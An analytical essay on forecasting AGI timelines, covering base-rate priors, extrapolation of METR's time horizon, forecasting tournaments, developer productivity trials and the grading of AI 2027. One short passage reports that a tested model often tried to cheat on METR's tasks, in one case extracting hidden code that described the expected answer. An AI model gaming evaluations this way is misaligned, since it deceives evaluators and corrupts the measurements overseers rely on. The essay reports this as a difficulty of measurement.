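Davidson's results depend most on the first-year chance, and he uses four reference classes to estimate it.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
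| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The 11 successes he lists among ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years. He lowered his conservative estimate because he had picked fields that succeeded. For the upper limit from transformative technologies, he assumes that history contains two comparable events, but he concedes that the true number may be zero. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but solving one probably has little in common with building AGI.

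One reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, an online summary of Davidson's work, objected that the same prior should apply to mind reading or to technology that greatly extends human life. Davidson had anticipated this kind of objection. If researchers are working on ten transformative technologies and the expected number to arrive in a decade is below 0.5, we can't give each of them a high yearly chance. He uses this reasoning to set the upper limit in the third row.

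His range is 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best single estimate is 1/300. He says people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more, and he considers all four arguments fairly weak.

People who cite decades of failure as a reason for long timelines often overestimate how much that failure should lengthen them. If the chance of AGI in the first year of research was 1/300, 70 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance to 1/370, so most of the scepticism was already in the starting estimate. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

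### Years, researchers and computing power

A year of research in 1960 involved far fewer people and far less computing power than a year does today. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a percentage increase in the total amount of research, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would take place by 2036. In 2021 his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. The computing power estimate rose to 28% if he assumed a high chance of AGI in the first year and started counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable.

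The start date could also be much earlier, such as 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this start date reduces the probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%. Davidson replies that ancient years should count for less because technology changed very slowly then. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the probability rose to 3.1%.

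He then gave each version of the calculation an initial weight by intuition, and reduced the weight of those that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely. The overall result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. Combining reference classes is sensible, but two people can still disagree about how much weight each deserves.

Some critics reject the method. One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a 2022 guide from the research group Epoch AI, called the method "useless" because no clear-cut event counts as the first trial. Davidson accepts that AI research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. He compared his results with those of a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that the two agree to within a factor of two after a few decades.

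More importantly, the method deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI. Davidson meant it as a starting point, and even today's long-timeline forecasters have moved far from it. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert now says 80%. To reach 80%, a forecaster needs either a very different prior or, starting from 20%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. The definitions aren't identical, but both require AI that does nearly all cognitive work at a cost comparable to a person's. A forecaster with a median of 2050 therefore can't claim that only those with earlier dates have departed from the base rate.

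### Extending the time horizon

Extrapolating a trend uses some of the evidence that Davidson left out. METR's time horizon is the obvious trend to extrapolate, because it has grown roughly exponentially for years. The longest horizon that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably was 16 hours. Growing from there to 2,000 hours, about what a person works in a year, would take about seven doublings. That is 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the recent rate, or 49 months if it doubles every seven, the rate METR estimated in 2025 from the previous six years of models.

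The starting point matters less. If models can already do a 40-hour task, as Faisal reports, they need between five and six more doublings to do a task that takes a working year. At his figure of 3.6 months per doubling, they would get there in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028.

Getting from this calculation to a date for AGI takes several assumptions, including that the doubling time stays the same. It could shorten if AI speeds up AI research. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed has a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, according to Mowshowitz. If the horizon grew twice as fast, the 28 months would become 14. Growth could also slow if companies can no longer pay for ever more computing power.

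The calculation also uses the 50% horizon, although an employee who failed half of her assignments wouldn't keep her job. In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes more than nine doublings, or about 37 months at the faster rate and 65 at the slower one.

Even the measurements involve judgment. METR (2026), a summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated its attempts to cheat. They detected cheating more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

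Progress on software tasks also has to carry over to other work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report from November 2026, describes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Agents had up to eight hours per task, and the best agent completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law. In some other fields, safety filters lowered the scores of two leading models.

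Low scores in other fields don't necessarily rule out an early date. Suppose an AI system's horizon in law is a sixteenth of its horizon in software. Law is then four doublings behind, a delay of 16 to 28 months if both horizons grow at the same rate. A lower growth rate would matter much more, and Naam's data from inside OpenAI point to one.

Finally, the 2,000-hour threshold is a judgment call, with no theory behind that particular number. Raising it to ten years of work adds only 13 months to the forecast at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. The bigger assumption is that a system able to do a year-long software project could also do every other job, at a price employers would pay.

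In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a more modest use of the trend. They write that people should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, but they don't say by how much.

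Extrapolation has its own history of failure. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and decided that all technology accelerated in the same way. He later extended this law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar argument to predict a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off but thinks a new one always takes over and continues the overall trend. Anyone extrapolating the time horizon has to decide whether it is one of the curves that level off or part of the larger trend that doesn't, which is another choice of reference class.

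### What happened to the forecasts from 2022

People would have a reason to prefer trends or base rates if one had clearly produced better forecasts in the past, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to check. The best set comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts failed to persuade each other about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

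People often credit superforecasters' success on political questions to a habit of expecting the next few months to resemble the last few. That habit would have produced poor forecasts about AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
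| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. If we treat their forecasts as rival hypotheses and multiply the four ratios, the results favor the experts by about 65 to 1. That greatly overstates the evidence, because faster-than-expected progress in language models probably affected all four results. If we count the four results as a single surprise and use each group's average probability, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

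Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, but there, unlike in AI, their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

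Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

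The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction from AI. Accuracy on the 38 questions is therefore no guide to whose view of AI risk to trust. It may be no better a guide to whose AGI dates to trust, but the institute didn't test that. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

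### Generalists ahead of specialists in 2026

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did on at least one important question, contrary to their reputation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

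All of these dates were later than the trend implied. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Those doublings would take ten months at four months each, or 17 months at seven months each, so even the slower rate reaches eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The panel also predicted what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, and each group's median was between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a result of just over 3 hours for Mythos before the survey closed.

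Experts had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so the model needed five correct answers, and one reader noted that earlier models had collectively solved three already. The institute still found that when experts and superforecasters disagree, experts usually predict more progress, so the forecast for eight-hour tasks may be an exception.

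If AI reaches a time horizon of eight hours in 2028 and the horizon then doubles only every seven months, it will take about eight doublings, until about 2033, to reach 2,000 hours, or a working year. Yet the median superforecaster's year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047. Superforecasters must either expect the trend to slow or think that a system with a year-long horizon in software could still be far from AGI. Learning that the trend had held for another year would address only the first of these doubts.

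### The "outside view"

In forecasting, the "outside view" originally meant using a reference class, as opposed to an "inside view" based on the details of the case. Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that people should stop using both phrases. He had heard "outside view" applied to extending a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

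Kokotajlo's main complaint is that reference classes have a good reputation in forecasting research, and people use the phrase "outside view" to make their intuitions seem equally credible. Someone who says that AGI by 2030 is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset like Davidson's, which Kokotajlo cites as a proper example, or may just find the idea weird. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which need fewer cases and weaker similarities. By this standard, comparing AI with the arrival of a new intelligent species is an analogy, as are most comparisons with electricity. When someone said that we have to use the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, he replied that this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen many.

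A defender of base rates can accept Kokotajlo's vocabulary and still think he trusts detailed models too much. A model of an unprecedented event rests on many assumptions, and there are no past cases to test them against. Even a poor reference class limits how much a persuasive story can shift someone's forecast.

Most of the evidence for this reply comes from ordinary questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project that identified the first superforecasters ran a randomized trial of a one-hour course. The course covered the outside view, probability and common biases, so the trial can't isolate the effect of using base rates.

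The success of the two mechanical rules in the 2022 tournament, predicting no change and extending the trend, is a better argument for simple methods, but it doesn't help much with AGI. The two rules give nearly the same answer when a quantity barely moves. For AGI, predicting no change means it never arrives, while extending the time-horizon trend gives AI that can do a year of software work by about 2030.

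## Hands-on experience that argument cannot pass on

Base rates and trend lines are public, so anyone who doubts them can check them. Many forecasters also rely on what they have learned from using AI systems every day, which is harder to check and sometimes hard to describe. If that experience is good evidence, two people who have read the same papers can still have different evidence, which might make their disagreement reasonable.

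### Secret, costly and incommunicable evidence

Staff at AI companies see secret evidence, such as unreleased models and internal data, that outsiders could use perfectly well if the companies published it. The philosopher Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, describes two people who hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. One goes to bed, and the other stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. The next morning they reasonably disagree, until the second person mentions the later forecast. Insiders can also share part of a secret as a summary, as METR's researchers did when they published their estimate of how much faster AI development at Anthropic had become.

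Other evidence takes a long time to gather. Anyone can find out how often a coding agent loses track of a large project by giving it several large projects, but this takes weeks, and most people who argue about AGI are busy with other work.

Incommunicable evidence is a trained impression that its holder can't put into words. A strong chess player may sense that a position is lost before she can say why, and someone who has worked with AI agents for a thousand hours may sense that a model has misunderstood a problem. Only this kind of evidence can't, in principle, be shared through argument. Even then, another person might acquire the same impression by putting in the same thousand hours, in which case the evidence can be shared, but slowly.

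### What a reported impression is worth

In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks how he can hold three philosophical theses that David Lewis rejected, when Lewis was formidably intelligent and understood every argument for them. His best guess is that he has evidence Lewis lacked, in the form of an insight he doesn't know how to communicate, but he says he has no firm opinion about the right answer.

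Feldman replies that an insight doesn't count for more just because it is one's own. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window. One seems to see the dean outside, and the other sees nobody. Once they have told each other this, each should suspend judgment, because neither has any reason to think the mistake is the other's. Feldman's principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence". If I know that you have an impression, and that impressions like yours are somewhat reliable, your report should affect what I believe even if you can't explain the impression.

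Suppose two heavy users of AI agents, Ann and Ben, both start out thinking AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. After a year of daily use, Ann has a strong sense that it is close, and Ben has an equally strong sense that it isn't. Suppose also that 60% of heavy users would get Ann's impression if AGI were coming by 2035, and 40% would get it if AGI weren't. The rest would get Ben's. Ann's impression then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and moves her to 27%, while Ben's has a ratio of two thirds and moves him to 14%. When they exchange reports, the two ratios cancel out and both return to 20%, although neither has managed to describe what they sensed.

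Ann and Ben can reasonably go on disagreeing only if at least one of them thinks their own impressions are more reliable than the other's. Ann might have a good reason to think so, for example, if Ben only uses agents on a 20-year-old accounting system. But she can tell Ben that reason, and he can respond to it.

In *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, Fitelson refutes the simplest version of Feldman's principle with a card drawn at random from a deck. Suppose a friend has looked at the card, and I learn only that it is black. That doubles the chance that she has seen the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and seeing it would prove that the card is an ace. Yet the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, and Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that a later one also fails. Similarly, a programmer's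 excitement about AI may show that she has seen something remarkable without showing that AGI is near.

### Programmers who changed their minds

The best-known change of mind is Andrej Karpathy's, who formerly worked on AI at Tesla and OpenAI. According to Wiblin (2026), he called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. Willison (2026) reproduces a February 2026 statement in which Karpathy wrote that it was "hard to communicate" how much programming had changed. He added, with some qualifications, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

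Karpathy could pass on much of what he learned. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* relays his example of an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, solving problems on its own. Three months earlier, he said, this would have taken him a whole weekend. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he says he can't remember when he last corrected the agent, and that people "had to look as of December" to see the change. Such evidence takes effort to gather, but a sceptic could have gathered it by giving an agent the same task and counting the corrections.

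Other programmers had similar experiences at about the same time. *November Inflection* quotes Adam Tornhill, who had been programming for almost four decades and wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025. It adds that the Christmas holiday helped spread the change, because people who had been too busy to try the new models finally had time. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer estimates that agents helped with 20% of his coding effort in August and about 60% after the winter's improvements, though he says they still sometimes need help and direction.

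Some hands-on experience seems hard to put into words. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) uses agents heavily and says he struggles to describe how he works with them, partly because the available words make agents sound like people. He finds that users talk about "vibes" more than anything else.

These reports are more convincing because several of the people had been unimpressed before, so they weren't just confirming what they had hoped. But the reports are a biased sample, since a programmer who tried an agent over Christmas and noticed nothing special had less reason to write about it. Readers would have seen few posts like that even if many programmers had the same experience.

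### METR's trial of experienced developers

Programmers can be wrong about how much AI helps them, even right after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available.

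| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers afterward thought it had taken about 80. Their estimate of AI's effect had been off by 43 percentage points beforehand, and using AI reduced that error by only four points.

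The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it was faster.

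A defender of hands-on experience can object that the trial's participants hadn't had enough of it, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial can't show how someone with a thousand hours of use would do.

The setting also made it hard for AI to help, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The first lesson is also more relevant to AGI forecasters. The developers got even the direction of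 the effect wrong when judging their own work on familiar projects.

### What had changed by 2026

The finding of a slowdown is probably out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time and the new developers 4% less. The confidence intervals were −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

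METR thinks AI was probably helping more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but would take AI only two. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for these gaps and estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favor large gains.

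A developer who said in the spring of 2025 that AI made him faster may well have been wrong, and the same claim a year later was probably right. Sceptics who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools are using old evidence. But the follow-up doesn't confirm the enormous gains that some users report.

Those reports are much higher than anything METR has measured. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One likely reason is that AI encourages people to take on quick jobs they would otherwise skip. METR's example is a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project, which sounds a little like Karpathy's.

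METR also compared some of these claims with the work itself. Seven respondents had said, in at least two answers, that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the benefit was in quantity rather than value. Seven people are too few for a general conclusion, and some valuable work never becomes public.

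Counting output on a larger scale doesn't rely on anyone's impressions, but it can be just as misleading. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI raised counts of code, such as lines written or changes submitted, by 14 to 51%. AI can raise these counts by writing longer code that does the same thing. In their own trial, developers with AI produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Counting lines would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the trial found a 19% slowdown. Some of the extra code may have added useful features, but a line count doesn't measure how much.

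### From a useful tool to a date for AGI

An impression of an AI system could be evidence of how useful it is now, how fast AI is improving, or how far away AGI is. METR's trial tested only the first of these, and people might be better at noticing change. If someone always overstates AI's usefulness by the same factor, the error cancels out when we divide one of their answers by another. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. That is growth of about 54%, even if both figures are too high by the same factor. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and enthusiasm about new models may have made the old ones seem worse. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people, so that it doesn't have to rely on memory.

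Users can be right that agents have become far more useful and still overestimate how much the underlying models have improved. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of these tasks, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 54%. A user would feel that agents had suddenly started to work, though the success rate on each step had risen by only seven percentage points. Simon Willison, quoted in *November Inflection*, similarly describes the change in late 2025 as an incremental improvement that crossed an invisible line. Sceptics should also worry about this arithmetic, because an agent that fails at nearly everything may be only a small improvement away from being useful.

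Impressions are weakest as evidence of how far away AGI is. Programmers see AI in the field where it is most capable, and a year of watching it write code teaches them little about whether it could run a hospital. Karpathy's statements about December concern programming and don't give a date for AGI. Wiblin thinks the evidence from 2026 is less decisive than it looks, and he considers the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world ones one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Daily users may know more about this gap than benchmarks can show, because they give agents vague instructions and see what goes wrong. But that experience could support a long timeline as easily as a short one.

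### Whether heavy use shortens timelines

If hands-on experience explained much of the disagreement, heavy users of AI should have different timelines from light users with similar knowledge. METR's survey measured productivity rather than timelines, but people who used AI more reported larger productivity gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have overcorrected or done work that AI helps with less. If METR is right, knowing about the trial changed how its staff judged their own experience.

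People who expect a lot from AI have more reason to try it, and people who find it useless tend to stop, so a finding that heavy users expect AGI sooner wouldn't show that use had changed their minds. Suppose half of a group has short timelines, half has long ones, and using AI changes no one's forecast. If 80% of the first half and 40% of the second become heavy users, two thirds of the heavy users will have short timelines, compared with a quarter of everyone else.

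Following the same people over time removes that problem, but other things change while they gain experience. Between October and December 2025, Karpathy gained two months of experience, but the models also improved and his colleagues were changing their minds too. To isolate the effect of use, researchers could ask a group of forecasters for their AGI timelines, pay a random half of them to use agents every day for a month, and then ask everyone again. METR has suggested nearly the reverse for a future survey, in which some respondents would lose access to AI for a month. METR wants to measure how much people value the tools, but it could also ask for their AGI timelines before and after.

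## Why near-term results barely separate short from long timelines

Forecasters who distrust one another's impressions of AI can still wait for results that everyone can see. AI systems set new records almost every month, but even a few years of this does little to bring short- and long-timeline forecasters together, because both sides often expected the same records. Such results are barely diagnostic, meaning that their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

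### How little a successful prediction can change

Suppose "AGI is near" means arrival by 2035. Two forecasters agree that a trend such as the growth of METR's time horizon has a 90% chance of continuing for another year if AGI is near and a 70% chance if it is not. If the trend continues, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If it breaks, the ratio is 0.1/0.3, or one third.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap |
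|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Trend continues for a year | 24% | 84% | 59 points |
| Trend breaks | 8% | 57% | 49 points |
| Five independent confirmations | 47% | 93% | 47 points |

A year of rapid progress narrows the gap by about one point. A break in the trend would narrow it by 11 points, but the first forecaster gives that only a 26% chance and the second 14%.

### Five confirmations of one trend

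The last row of the table is based on the assumption that, once we know whether AGI is near, one year's result doesn't help us predict the next. In real trends, it does. Whatever kept the time horizon growing in 2025, such as rising spending on computing power, probably helped to keep it growing in 2026. So after one good year, both forecasters should be more confident of another, whether or not AGI is near.

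Suppose that after the first year the forecasters give the trend a 95% chance of continuing each year if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it is far. Each later confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The five confirmations together have a ratio of 1.6 instead of 3.5. The forecasters end up at 29% and 86%, still 58 points apart.

Records on different tests in the same year can likewise provide overlapping evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a computer-use benchmark are quite correlated with scores on three others, perhaps because one underlying ability affects them all. Five records set by one model in a week may therefore provide little more evidence than a single record.

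Forecasting methods can share errors too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated the time horizon, the speedup that AI gives programmers, and revenue to get three estimates of when companies would have an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs, and all three methods relied on one model of how quickly AI would improve. If AI improves more slowly than that model assumes, all three dates are too early. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously picked inputs that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

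### Obstacles that come late

Many forecasters with long timelines expect benchmark scores to keep rising for now as AI gets better at well-defined tasks. They expect problems later with reliability, learning on the job, physical work or adoption by businesses. Someone who thinks these obstacles will delay AGI until 2045 can agree with Kokotajlo about nearly every software benchmark for 2027.

According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. Epoch AI also analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate, and although the group with later dates did slightly better, the difference could easily be chance. Only about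 a tenth of the respondents expected such machines after 2040, so the survey tests short timelines against medium ones better than against long ones.

RE-Bench is a benchmark of machine learning research problems, scored against a human expert baseline of 1. The best AI score was 0.61 at the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. A forecaster with short timelines can reasonably count this as a step toward automated research, while one with long timelines can reply, as Epoch AI does, that the problems are unusually clean and that real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

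Obstacles that people expect in the 2030s are hard to test in the 2020s, and a missed date is only weak evidence against short timelines. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, including a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. If 2027 passes without it, their probability of AGI by 2035 falls only to 78% (70/90). Someone who started at 20%, with 1% on 2027, would fall to 19%. Early in 2026, even the AI Futures Project guessed that at the end of the year it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether AI progress would take off in 2027.

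If a forecaster expects an obstacle to slow AI later but never says when it should start to matter, no result can count against her forecast. Someone who expects long timelines because AI can't learn on the job, for example, should be able to name a job that agents still won't manage in 2028.

### Forecasts too vague to fail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the AI agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that many companies would find uses for them anyway. The AI Futures Project later judged this broadly accurate. Almost anyone would have agreed with the prediction in advance, including Erdil, so its likelihood ratio between short and long timelines is close to 1. The scenario also described companies training models to follow a written specification, which they were already doing when it came out, and the project called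 that "an easy one". A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

Sceptics have their own versions. "Language models will never truly understand anything" would survive almost any benchmark result.

Even a numerical forecast leaves some room for argument once the result is known. The AI Futures Project says its biggest miss was a prediction about how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey. It then wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier. A different measure may well have been better, but the group questioned this one after seeing the result, much as a sceptic might reject a benchmark after AI passes it.

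### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is still one of the best tests available, because it made many dated, numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

The average conceals large differences. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the project's original graph, which contained an error.

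The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The project got 58 to 66% by averaging across categories, such as benchmarks and revenue. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

In August the project raised the estimate to 70–90%. Progress may have sped up, but the project had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The dropped SWE-bench Verified prediction had been one of the clearest misses, so removing it may explain part of the increase.

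At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. Its takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The slower pace is evidence against the exact schedule, but *AI 2027* described only the most likely year, and its authors' median estimates were already somewhat later.

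A pace between half and full speed in 2025 counts against some reasons for long timelines more than others. Suppose the chance of seeing that pace was 50% if AGI is near, 40% if AGI is far because of late obstacles, and 5% if it is far because current methods are about to stall. These figures are invented, but they seem roughly fair to each view.

Suppose two forecasters each begin with a 20% probability that AGI is near. The first puts the other 80% on late obstacles, and the grading should move her from 20% to 24%. The second splits the other 80% equally between late obstacles and a stall. Her probability that AGI is near should rise to 36%, and her probability of a stall should fall from 40% to 7%. The grading is therefore strong evidence that progress was not about to stop, but weak evidence against Erdil's view. Even so, a sceptic who expected a stall can't simply switch to late obstacles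 and keep the same date for AGI.

The AI Futures Project graded only its own scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. A better test would also grade a long-timeline scenario with as many numerical predictions. The comparison would then depend much less on guesses like my 40%.

### Predictions that failed on both sides

Short-timeline forecasters can object that this account is too favourable to sceptics. Many sceptics predicted that AI would fail at things it can now do, not that it would progress steadily and then meet late obstacles. The results since 2024 therefore helped distinguish the two views when they came in, even though in hindsight everyone seems to have expected them.

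In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts did to the AI results that followed. In 2025, one sceptic gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years and didn't expect AI agents to improve rapidly. Within months, experienced programmers were reporting that coding agents had started to work.

But dated predictions have failed in both directions:

| Prediction | What happened | Error |
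|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: an AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this by October | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code by September | It fell well short across the industry | Too fast |
| 2025 survey: 62% on Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 82% | Too slow |
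| 2025 survey: $16 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Ajeya Cotra's model from 2020: algorithms improve by 30% a year | About 200% a year | Too slow |

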